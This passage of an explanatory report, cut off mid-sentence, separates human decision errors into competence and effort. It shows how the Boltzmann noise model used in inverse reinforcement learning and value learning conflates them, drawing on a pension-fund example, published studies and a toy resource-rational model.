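# Competence and effort as separate dimensions of bounded rationality in models of human behaviour

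## What does it mean to split human error into competence and effort?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people decide with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Herbert Simon launched it in 1955 with *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, in which he replaced the perfect maximiser of economic theory with someone who searches until an option looks good enough. The subject has since become useful in engineering, because a machine that learns what people want by watching what they do must judge whether an odd choice was what the person wanted or a mistake. Some mistakes happen because the person lacks the skill to decide well, and others because the person has the skill but doesn't put in the thought.

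Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, demonstrations or feedback so that a machine can act on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a well-studied version. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical description of a goal (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour, which is useful when nobody can write the function down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality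 by 16–24%.

Goal inference is a close relative that starts from a list of candidate goals and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how plausible the goal was before the person acted. The middle term is the probability that someone with that goal would act as this person did. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal, then rescaling the results so they add up to one, gives the probability of each goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out the calculation this way and infers the person's beliefs along with her goal, since someone may walk to an empty cupboard because she thinks the biscuits are in it.

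The difficulty starts with the middle term, the human model, which is the rule that turns a person's goals and limits into behaviour. The observer has to assume this rule because actions alone don't reveal it. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) assumed that agents tend to act rationally within the constraints of their environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually makes a similar assumption, that the person acts at least approximately optimally. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) notes that any reward-learning method embeds a model of the human who generated the data, including the methods that train chatbots on people's comparisons of two answers.

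Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, said that it is wrong to assume people are optimal, but that we can't code in exactly how they fall short because we don't know. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had the same concern. A system has to separate the good part of a person's decisions from the bad part if it is to learn from her and do better than she does. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano urged people working on goal inference to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes.

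When a model of human behaviour is wrong, there may be no reward function that makes it fit what people do. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example from a simulated driving task. The researchers generated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then assumed full attention and looked for the mix of rewards, randomness and discounting that best fitted those drives. Even the best mix did not capture the driving.

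### A saver picks the worse fund

Suppose a saver is choosing between two pension funds that hold the same shares. Fund A charges lower fees, so it will leave her with more money at retirement, but she picks fund B.

She may have wanted B, perhaps because it comes with an adviser she trusts. A careful and able chooser who cared only about money would almost never pick B, so if she is careful and able, her choice is strong evidence that she cares about something else. A machine acting for her should then leave her with B and look for an option with an adviser next time too.

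She may instead have found the fee tables too confusing to tell which fund was better, and chosen as if by coin toss. A person who wants only money would then pick B half the time, and even a person who certainly prefers B would pick it only twice as often, so her choice can at most double the odds that she wanted B. The machine should keep roughly its earlier estimate of what she wants, and either explain the fees or move her to A. It should expect the same mistake next year, however much money is involved.

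Or she didn't look closely. Comparing the fees would have taken her twenty minutes, which she spent on something else. Her choice between A and B is again weak evidence about whether she wants money, but her decision not to look is evidence of how much she values her evening or how little she thought the choice mattered. She may not want any help if she was right about the amount at risk, but if she underestimated it, a reminder of the sum might be enough.

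Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, ran an experiment similar to this story. They asked 730 people (Harvard staff, Wharton MBA students and Harvard undergraduates) to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real funds that track the S&P 500 share index, and tied payment to the portfolios' later performance. Such funds have almost identical returns before fees. The experimenters handled the investments themselves, so no fund could offer better advice or customer service, and the best choice was to put everything in the cheapest fund. Almost nobody did. When given only the prospectuses, staff paid 2.01 percentage points more in fees than they had to, MBA students 1.12 and undergraduates 1.22. A desire for extra services can't explain this, so the remaining explanations are that participants couldn't tell which fund was cheapest or didn't look.

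### Competence is a curve and effort is a point on it

On a graph with thinking along the bottom and decision quality up the side, a person's competence is her whole curve, which shows the quality of decision she reaches for any given amount of thinking. Her effort is the amount of thinking she does before she stops, measured in minutes, attention or steps of computation. Competence stays fixed in the short run, while effort can change from one decision to the next.

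This gives a simple way to write down an error. Let Q* be the quality of the best available decision, q(e) the quality she reaches with effort e, and q_max the top of her own curve. Then

Q* − q(e) = (Q* − q_max) + (q_max − q(e))

More thinking would have closed the gap in the second bracket but not the one in the first. This split measures the two gaps without assigning blame for them, because low competence can cause low effort. A saver whose curve rises slowly may stop early because each extra hour gains her so little. Competence is also not a single number, because curves can cross. Someone who knows only the rule "take the lowest fee" does better in the first minute than an analyst who builds a spreadsheet, but the analyst may do better by the end of the day.

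Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, compared a person doing a task to a farmer who decides how much labour and water to put into a field whose soil and climate he can't change. They wrote performance as P = f(STP, R), where R stands for the mental resources the person invests and STP for "subject-task parameters", the conditions the person has to take as given. In their example, a man counts roosters and hens in a barnyard. The light and his skill at telling the birds apart are given, but he chooses how much attention to put into the counting. Navon and Gopher also adopted two terms from earlier work by Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow, calling performance resource-limited where more resources would improve it and data-limited where they would not.

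In economics, Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, call a person's stock of skills, rules and strategies "cognitive capital" and treat mental effort as labour. Computer scientists build a similar relation between effort and quality into anytime algorithms, which are programs that can return an answer whenever someone stops them and generally return a better one the longer they run. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed ways to manage systems made of such programs when computing the best answer is infeasible or not worth the resources.

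Two further quantities affect the outcome and are easy to confuse with competence and effort. Task difficulty is how much thinking a given person needs to reach a given quality. Navon and Gopher's formula puts difficulty and skill in the same box, since both the complexity of a task and the performer's practice count as subject-task parameters. Masís, Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *The Value of Learning and Cognitive Control Allocation*, give them separate symbols. Their equations reduce to

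accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(b − automaticity × control / difficulty))

where automaticity is the ability that comes with practice, control is the mental effort a person exerts, and b is a constant. A skilled pianist has high automaticity and needs little control for a perfect performance. But automaticity and difficulty appear only as a ratio, so doubling both leaves the curve exactly where it was. One person's curve on one task can't show whether she is weak or the task is hard. For that, an observer has to compare several people on the same task, or the same person on several tasks.

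Stakes are how much a person gains by choosing well instead of badly. They often influence effort, but they are a property of the options, and people can misjudge them. Xing's distinction between comparisons that are "hard because close" and "hard because hidden" shows why stakes and difficulty need separate names. If two funds' fees differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, savers will split about evenly between them, and those who choose wrong will lose almost nothing. If the fees differ by two points but the charge is in a footnote, savers may also split about evenly, but the mistake is expensive. A learner that ignores attention will infer from both splits that the funds are worth about the same.

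### How to tell the two kinds of error apart

By these definitions, errors of effort should shrink when people have more time or higher stakes, and errors of competence should shrink with training or tools, which suggests a way to test for each.

Choi and colleagues' experiment comes close to applying this distinction. Some participants received an extra page listing each fund's fees in dollars. The prospectuses already contained these figures, so the page mainly saved people the effort of looking for them. It helped a little, but 90% of staff and undergraduates and 81% of MBA students who received it still failed to minimise fees. Some of the staff instead received a page explaining that all S&P 500 funds try to copy the same index. This lowered fees modestly, but the effect was only marginally significant.

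Choi and colleagues conclude that financial illiteracy is the main source of the mistakes, and they found that people with more financial knowledge paid less in fees. I think the case for competence is good but not conclusive, because that finding is a correlation and one page of answers is little training. The most telling evidence comes from how participants used past returns. The experimenters had picked funds whose advertised long-run returns were higher where fees were higher, a misleading pattern that arose because the figures covered different periods. A page that highlighted those returns pushed students towards the wrong fund but made no difference to staff, apparently because staff had already made the effort to find those numbers, which were the wrong ones to use.

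Paying people more or giving them tools can be a misleading test of whether their errors come from competence or effort. If people do no better for more money, they may lack the skill, but they may also have already been trying as hard as they could, or the task may be so easy that they had no room to improve. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies of incentives, and the most common result was no change in average performance. Tools are ambiguous because something like a list of fees lets people do better with the same amount of thought, but also lets them think less. It helps to measure how much people think, for instance by response times.

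### Hard cases

Working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, involves both competence and effort. Navon and Gopher treat it as something to allocate, as when the man in the barnyard decides how much of it to use on the hens. Camerer and Hogarth list a terrific short-term memory as a form of cognitive capital. Both treatments are reasonable because they describe different things. How much a person can hold in mind is a matter of competence, and how much of that capacity they use on a particular decision is a matter of effort.

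Fatigue is harder to classify. Suppose the saver compares funds badly at eleven at night. Perhaps her curve has sunk, so the same twenty minutes produce a worse decision, or thinking has become more unpleasant and she gives up after five. One could offer her a large reward and time her. If she works for the full twenty minutes and does as well as she would in the morning, the problem was effort. If she still does badly after twenty minutes, her competence has dropped for the night, and "fixed in the short run" must mean hours, not days. Navon and Gopher allow for this, since their subject-task parameters include transient properties of the performer.

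A learned habit of not checking is harder to classify. Suppose the saver always ticks the first fund on the list. She spends no thought on the choice, so by definition her error is one of effort. But raising the stakes may not help, because she never considers what they are, while a short lesson about fees might. By the test, then, the error would be one of competence. I would keep to the definition when explaining a single choice, but treat the habit as part of her competence when predicting her next ten, since she will bring it to each one.

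Past effort also builds present skill. Masís and colleagues give the example of a student who can keep typing with two fingers or type more slowly for a while to learn to type properly. In their simulation of six rounds, an agent that took future benefits into account always chose the task it could learn. It exerted more control than a short-sighted agent at first and less later on, and it ended with more reward. Someone who saw only the last round would report high competence and low effort, and would miss the earlier effort that produced the competence. What counts as effort therefore depends on when observation begins. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that useful cognitive capital builds up over days or years, not within an experiment of one to three hours, so it is reasonable to treat competence as fixed within a single session.

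A value learner that watches someone for months can't assume that the person already knows what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films she likes. They model the person as a learner whose average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour vanishes over time. An observer can work out which action is best for such a person, but they prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much she values each alternative.

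### There is no standard version of the split

The division into competence and effort is a way of organising several literatures. They don't share it as an established model, and works that use the same words can mean different things by them. In *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, Xiang and Gershman define competence as what a person can do at maximum effort, and effort as the proportion of that competence she uses, from 0 to 1. Under these definitions, an expert at half effort produces the same output as a novice who has half the expert's competence and works at full effort, and the novice's effort is twice the expert's. This report measures effort in minutes of thought, and by that measure the two might have made the same effort.

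Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, separate competence from effort in yet another way. They analysed 400 older adults who described aloud how they would move through a supermarket to collect ingredients, with the goal fixed. One number per person measures how strongly they favour the better moves, and four more measure effort: speaking time, amount of text, turns of dialogue and pauses. In partly simulated data, they recovered all five with little cross-talk, but they had generated those data by varying the five independently. Effort in their model records how laboriously a person reached a choice but does not improve the choice, so the model has no curve relating effort to choice quality. One participant may talk at length because she is struggling, and another because she is being thorough.

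## What does the standard noise model lump together?

The most popular human model in value learning covers every kind of mistake with a single number. It assumes that people usually pick good options and that the worse an option is, the less often they pick it. Researchers call it the Boltzmann model, after a formula of the same shape in physics. If V(a) is the value of option a to a person, the probability that she picks it is

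P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

where the sum runs over every available option b, including a. When beta is zero she picks at random, and as beta grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If the choice has later consequences, V(a) includes their value too. With only two options, the formula reduces to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value between them.

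### The formula began as a theory of choice

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom of choice. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) explains that, under this axiom, each option has a positive desirability and people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total. Making desirability the exponential of reward gives the Boltzmann formula, with beta included in the reward. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula for people who make no mistakes. They always choose what they like best, but their choices look random to an observer who can't see everything they like.

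Rawat and Rust trace how the formula entered machine learning. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which applies Bayes' rule to reward functions. They used the Boltzmann formula for the probability of an action and treated departures from the best action as optimisation errors. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula differently. They looked for the distribution over whole routes that was as random as possible while matching certain totals in the observed behaviour, such as distance driven on each type of road. This maximum-entropy method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of taxi trips in Pittsburgh.

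In different derivations of the formula, the randomness represents hidden tastes, failed optimisation or the observer's ignorance. None of them includes how long a person thought or how well she thinks.

The formula stayed popular partly because it is easy to compute. Rawat and Rust point out that other natural assumptions about the noise, such as a normal distribution, give no simple expression and need heavy approximation. The formula also tolerates mistakes by the person being observed. If an observer assumes perfect rationality, a single mistake has probability zero under the person's true goal, so Bayes' rule permanently eliminates that goal. Under the Boltzmann model every option has some chance of being chosen, so a mistake only makes the true goal less likely, and later choices can raise its probability again.

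Noise can even help an observer infer what someone values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) considers a choice between an option worth θ and an option worth nothing. A perfect chooser takes the first option whether θ is 1 or 100, so her choices don't reveal how much she values it. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. An observer who knows β can therefore work out θ from how often she takes the first option.

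### Caring more looks like being more able

An observer who doesn't know beta can't infer the scale of a person's values from their choices, because beta and value appear in the formula only as a product. Doubling every value and halving beta leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose two savers choose many times between the same two funds. One picks the cheaper fund 73% of the time and the other 88%. In the standard model, beta times the utility gap between the funds is then about 1 for the first saver and 2 for the second. The second may care twice as much about money, or she may care the same amount but choose more reliably. She could be more reliable because she understands fees better or because she spends longer on them. Observing more choices between these funds would give a more precise estimate of beta times the gap, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

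Modellers often leave beta out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. Anything that makes a person reliable then shows up as stronger desire. A machine that used these estimates to divide a budget between the two savers would give more weight to the more careful one.

The problem is limited for one person with a constant beta, because her choices still reveal the ratios between value gaps, for instance that lower fees matter to her twice as much as a good adviser. But if beta reflects effort, it can't stay constant from one decision to the next.

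### A hidden gap counts the same as an obvious one

Apart from beta, the two-option formula's only input is the difference in value between the options. It ignores how hard that difference is to find. For example, a player might be able to win a knight in one chess position by taking it, and in another only through a six-move manoeuvre. If the alternative is equally bad in both positions, the Boltzmann model predicts the same error rate, but a beginner will usually see the capture and almost never find the manoeuvre.

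*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant beta with a function β(s), whose value can differ in each situation s. A low beta in the second position would account for the beginner's failure. Some work on human feedback to AI systems similarly fits a beta to each rater or each item. But the confusion between caring and ability now arises separately in every situation. Watching someone repeatedly make the same two-way choice yields one number, how often she picks each option, and leaves two unknowns, beta and the gap. To separate them, the observer needs a further rule, such as one that ties beta to the number of moves a player must look ahead.

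### Higher stakes always remove mistakes

With beta at 1 and a gap of 1, a person chooses correctly 73% of the time. With a gap of 10, that rises to 99.995% (about one mistake in 22,000 choices). For any beta above zero, a large enough gap brings the error rate as close to zero as one likes.

This suits errors of effort but not errors of competence. Offering the chess beginner ten times as much money won't make her find the six-move manoeuvre. The model assumes that everyone's competence curve reaches the best available decision, and that people make that decision whenever the stakes are high enough. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, which fits badly with a constant beta except on tasks where people already made few mistakes.

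The same assumption distorts inference. Suppose a saver makes a single choice with a gap of 10 and gets it wrong. The model gives this mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if she wants money and 1 in 2 if she is indifferent to it. The mistake therefore multiplies the odds that she is indifferent by about 11,000. A learner that uses this model draws its strongest conclusions from the largest mistakes, even when the person made them because the problem was too hard.

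A modeller can avoid this by lowering beta as the stakes rise, for instance by measuring each gap as a share of the total at stake. But then beta no longer describes the person alone, and the predictions depend on which scaling rule the modeller picks.

### People repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, and an observer knows that she wants a short walk, but she has taken route A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. Given the goal and the situation, it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, so the observer cannot use her past mistakes to predict future ones.

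Assuming this independence can also mislead an observer who doesn't know the goal. Suppose that route C is unavailable, that the walker either wants a short journey or likes the scenery on route A, and that she takes the route she prefers 73% of the time. Each day on route A then multiplies the odds that she likes the scenery by 2.7, and ten days multiply them by 22,000. But if she settled on route A on the first day and never reconsidered, she made only one decision, and the odds should have been multiplied by only 2.7.

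Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(β × J), where J is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. They assume that a person keeps to one policy, so she repeats her mistakes. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy she has. There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another.

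The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human players, although the only human play it used was the earlier part of the same game, which lasted under three minutes.

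Laidlaw and Dragan supplied the true reward in these tests, so the results show that their model predicts behaviour better, but not that it infers goals better. They expect better prediction to improve goal inference, but left that to future work. Their model also doesn't explain why a mistake repeats. They mention consistent biases, muscle memory and limited computing power as possible reasons, and these include both competence and effort.

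### Copies of an option change the predicted error

Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. If a modeller adds two more paths on the right, almost identical to the existing right-hand path, the probability of going left drops to a quarter.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 77 online participants, who saw either the original pair of good paths or that pair plus two extra paths on the right. 47.5% went left with the original pair, compared with 41% with the extra paths. For the second group, the Boltzmann model, adjusted for the first group's preferences, predicted 23%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble many others, predicted 47.5%. Only 37 people saw the extra paths, but this small test was enough to reject the Boltzmann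 prediction.

The beta fitted to a person's choices depends on how the modeller lists her options. Suppose a saver chooses between a good fund worth 1 and a bad fund worth 0. With beta at 1, the model predicts that she will pick the good fund 73% of the time. If the modeller lists the bad fund ten times under slightly different names, the prediction falls to 21%. If she still picks the good fund 73% of the time, the fitted beta will be 3.3 instead of 1, and she will look more than three times as rational even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

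The same problem affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. Bobu and colleagues found that a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from a movement that resembles many other possible movements and too much from an unusual one. They tested an alternative model, which accounts for similarity between movements, on demonstrations from 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Their model generally gave steadier conclusions from a single demonstration, but the Boltzmann model was steadier when they pooled all 12. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the steadier model wasn't necessarily more accurate.

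### What it costs to treat bias as noise

Chan and colleagues measured how much less accurately a learner infers people's rewards when it assumes Boltzmann noise but people's errors are systematic. They simulated the people because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred reward against that person's true reward.

They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part of it at a time. A simulated person might overestimate her control over random events, expect good luck, dislike losses more than she likes gains, or look only a few steps ahead. An observer then inferred the reward from her behaviour, and they scored the observer by the probability it gave to the true reward. The main tests used 20 small, randomly generated decision problems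 with 64 possible rewards each. Other tests used a grid and a driving simulator.

When the observer knew the person's bias exactly, biased behaviour was often more informative than perfect behaviour. In the driving test, the driver had one of four possible levels of concern for speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in the same way at all four levels, so the observer learned almost nothing about her level from watching her. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed, so the observer gained about half of the possible information about her level.

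When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, its inferences became much worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In the grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby prize because a larger, more distant one was beyond her planning depth. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the nearby prize was worth nearly as much to her as the distant one. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one who assumed noise.

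These simulations favour structured models, because each person had exactly one bias and the observer could choose it from a short list. Real people may combine several. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a dieter who eats the doughnut in front of her but would commit today to a kale smoothie for tomorrow. An impulsive system pulls her towards the doughnut, and a deliberate system can resist, but resisting takes mental effort. The paper shows that standard IRL with Boltzmann noise can infer the wrong goals for such a person and recommend interventions that leave her worse off. This conclusion assumes that the deliberate system's goals are her real ones, which not everyone would accept.

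### A vague model can beat a detailed one that is wrong

One remedy is to give the human model more parameters. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) uses separate parameters for how flexibly a person acts, how much surprise she tolerates and how optimistic her beliefs are. But each extra parameter adds an assumption about the person that may be false.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) provides the main evidence for this danger. It used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or took points away. Some people played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. A simple robot modelled everyone as only trying to score well, with Boltzmann noise. A more elaborate robot modelled people as choosing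 moves to teach it which colours were safe.

The elaborate robot did worse than the simple one when people weren't teaching, as expected. It also did no better when they were, and the simple robot was slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. One reason was that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations, this mix of people cut the elaborate robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the simple robot's. But that would still have been enough for the elaborate robot to beat the simple one, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

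Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring goals. Some actions fit only one goal, so predicting exactly how often they occur doesn't improve the inference. The inference depends on how well the model handles actions that fit several goals.

This is a good argument for caution, but it only partly supports the Boltzmann account of error. Both robots modelled human error as Boltzmann noise and differed in how they modelled people's goals, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model of limited skill or limited thought would do better.

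Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about detailed models. They prove that a tiny error in the human model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof needs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under a smoothness condition, they show that

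average reward error ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never turns someone who prefers chocolate towards vanilla. A better human model lowers this ceiling on the reward error. It doesn't guarantee that every improvement reduces the error itself, so the result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's.

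Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model closer to how people played, the inferred landing spot became more accurate. But to build that model, they needed recordings of people whose goal they already knew.

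## What follows if people choose how hard to think?

Resource-rational analysis can represent someone who thinks harder because more is at stake, which the Boltzmann model cannot. It explains behaviour as the best use of limited thinking, given the time and effort that thinking takes. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) presents it as a method for psychologists, but the approach has also spread to proposals for aligning AI systems with people. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) attributes this spread to the difficulty of aligning a machine with people who have limited cognitive abilities and may not even have rational preferences.

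### Choosing among the strategies a person has

Resource-rational analysis starts from the set H of strategies that a particular brain can carry out. The best strategy h is the one in H that maximises

expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of running h

The cost is an opportunity cost. A strategy takes time and occupies mental capacity, and the person could have used both for something else.

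For the saver with two pension funds, H might contain "take the first fund on the list", "take the fund with the lowest fee" and "project both funds to retirement in a spreadsheet". The spreadsheet gives the best decision but takes an evening. This is worthwhile if her pension is large, but if it is small she does better to take the fund with the lowest fee and spend the evening on something else.

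She now chooses her effort by picking a strategy and deciding when to stop. Her competence consists of which strategies she has and how much she gets out of each step. If she never learned to use a spreadsheet, she can't choose that strategy this evening, however much money is at stake. She might also have a strategy that works badly for her. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

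This seems to ask too much of people. Finding the best strategy is often harder than the original decision, and a person would also have to decide how long to look for it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved this problem for people, who never solve it themselves but use what has worked.

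If people choose how hard to think, they should choose better in familiar situations than in new ones. Someone who picks a pension fund once every ten years, for example, has had little chance to learn how much thought to give the decision. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, found in experiments that people gradually learn which strategy gives the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. He also compared people's decisions with the best strategies he could compute, and estimated that people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

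### The value of one more thought

The same reasoning applies to each step within a strategy. The value of a further computation is how much it should improve the decision, minus the time and effort it takes. A resource-rational person keeps thinking while this value is positive and then stops.

Suppose the saver prefers fund A, and there is a 10% chance that a footnote contains a charge that would make B better by $500. Reading the footnote is worth $50 to her on average, so she should read it if she values the time and trouble at less than $50. If A would still be better even with the worst possible footnote, reading it is worth nothing, because she would pick A anyway.

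Looking one step ahead like this can make a person stop too early. Two facts may settle a choice only when combined, so neither seems worth looking up on its own. Working out the best sequence of thoughts would avoid this, but that is a hard planning problem. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people use the one-step rule anyway. Lieder and Griffiths report that this rule correctly predicted people's inefficient search for information in a simple choice experiment.

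Each extra bit of thinking also tends to help less than the last. Suppose one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, and that each time a person imagines pulling them, the better lever wins in her imagination 70% of the time. If she acts on a single imagined trial, she wins 58% of the time. If she imagines three trials and follows the majority, she wins 61%, and with five she wins 63%. Even if she always chose the better lever, she would win only 70%. Lieder and Griffiths describe a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues in which it is best to imagine just one trial if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. The best number of trials rises when the stakes rise relative to the value of the person's time, and in some experiments people chose the better option more consistently when they were paid more.

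People sometimes think too much. When they had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, they gathered more evidence than would have earned them the most points per second. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but they agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. A model can therefore be nearly right about how well people do overall and still be wrong about many of their individual steps, which is a problem for goal inference because it depends on those steps.

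### A toy model of two savers

The following toy model is an illustration, not a published result. It has the same parts as the model by Masís and colleagues, in which a person picks the level of mental effort that maximises reward times accuracy, minus the cost of effort. In their model the cost grows exponentially with effort, but here it grows linearly to keep the algebra short.

A saver chooses between two funds, one of which suits her goal. Without thinking she guesses, and after e units of thought

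accuracy = 0.5 + (c − 0.5)(1 − exp(−ke))

where c is the accuracy she would approach if she thought forever and k is how fast she gets there. Each unit of thought costs her κ (kappa), and choosing the right fund instead of the wrong one gains her the stakes, S. She picks the e that maximises S × accuracy − κe.

At any point, a little more thought brings her benefits at the rate Sk(c − 0.5)exp(−ke). She stops when this has fallen to κ, which happens at

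e* = (1/k) ln(Sk(c − 0.5)/κ)

If the quantity inside the logarithm is below 1, thinking doesn't pay and she guesses. Otherwise, putting e* back into the formula for accuracy gives

error = (1 − c) + κ/(Sk)

The term 1 − c is error due to limited competence, and it stays the same however much is at stake. The term κ/(Sk) is error that the person could remove by thinking harder but that isn't worth the effort, and it falls to a tenth when the stakes rise tenfold.

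Suppose two savers both have k = 1. Saver A has c = 0.90 and κ = 1. Saver B is more able, with c = 0.99, but thinking costs her nearly twice as much, with κ = 1.9. At S = 10, A thinks for 1.39 units and B for 0.95, and both pick the right fund 80% of the time. At S = 100, each thinks for 2.3 units longer, which raises A's accuracy to 89% and B's to 97.1%. At S = 3, A does better than B, because A thinks a little and picks the right fund 57% of the time, while B doesn't think at all.

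An observer who saw them only at S = 10 would give both the same beta, about 0.139. With that beta, the Boltzmann model predicts about one error in a million choices at S = 100, but A will actually err in 11% of choices and B in 2.9%. The observer could fit beta again at S = 100, but A's beta would then be 0.021, less than a sixth of its earlier value. A would look much less rational than she did at S = 10, even though she was thinking 2.7 times as long.

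The formula for error doesn't fully separate competence from effort. Speed of thought, k, is part of a person's competence curve, but it appears in the formula only in the ratio κ/k. If B had an ordinary cost of thinking (κ = 1) and a slow mind (k = 0.53), she would still make the same errors at every level of stakes. An observer couldn't tell from her choices whether she was slow or reluctant, but could tell by timing her. At S = 10, she would think for 1.80 units if she were slow and 0.95 if she were reluctant.

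### Inferring a goal from one surprising choice

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that a saver wants low fees (goal X) and a 10% chance that she wants a good adviser (goal Y). Each goal favours a different fund. With S = 100, the saver picks the fund that suits goal Y.

An observer who knows that she is like saver A would give this choice an 11% chance under X and an 89% chance under Y. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 for X and 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089 for Y, so the probability of X falls from 90% to 0.099/0.188, or 53%. The same calculation with the other two models gives very different answers.

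| Human model | Accuracy at S = 10 | Accuracy at S = 100 | Probability of X after the choice at S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver A | 80% | 89% | 53% |
| Saver B | 80% | 97.1% | 21% |
| Boltzmann, fitted at S = 10 | 80% | 99.9999% | 0.001% |

If she had made the same choice at S = 10, all three models would have left X at 69%. Their results differ at S = 100 only because they rest on different assumptions about how higher stakes affect errors, and no amount of data from S = 10 could show which assumption is right. A machine that used saver A's model would have good reason to ask her what she wants, while one that used the Boltzmann model would find her an adviser without asking.

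The calculation assumes that X and Y are the only possible goals, and that the saver would be equally accurate and have as much at stake under either. It also assumes that she knows the stakes and her own abilities, that she chooses her effort perfectly, and that the observer knows all this too.

Assuming that saver A is equally accurate under X and Y matters least, because the probability of X would only fall from 53% to 50% even if she never missed the right fund under Y. Assuming that she knows the stakes matters more. If she thinks that S is 10 when it is really 100, she stops after 1.39 units and is right 80% of the time, so the observer should leave the probability of X at 69%. The main result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the accuracy curve, because any curve that levels off below 100% leaves some errors at high stakes. A modeller could get a similar minimum error rate by adding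 a fixed chance of a random choice to the Boltzmann model, but would then need to estimate that chance for each person and each kind of problem.

### A default policy and the price of leaving it

Physics suggests another way to put a price on thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, measure it by how far it moves a person's choices. She starts with a default policy p0, the probability with which she would pick each option if she didn't think about this decision. Thinking changes these probabilities to p. She chooses p to maximise

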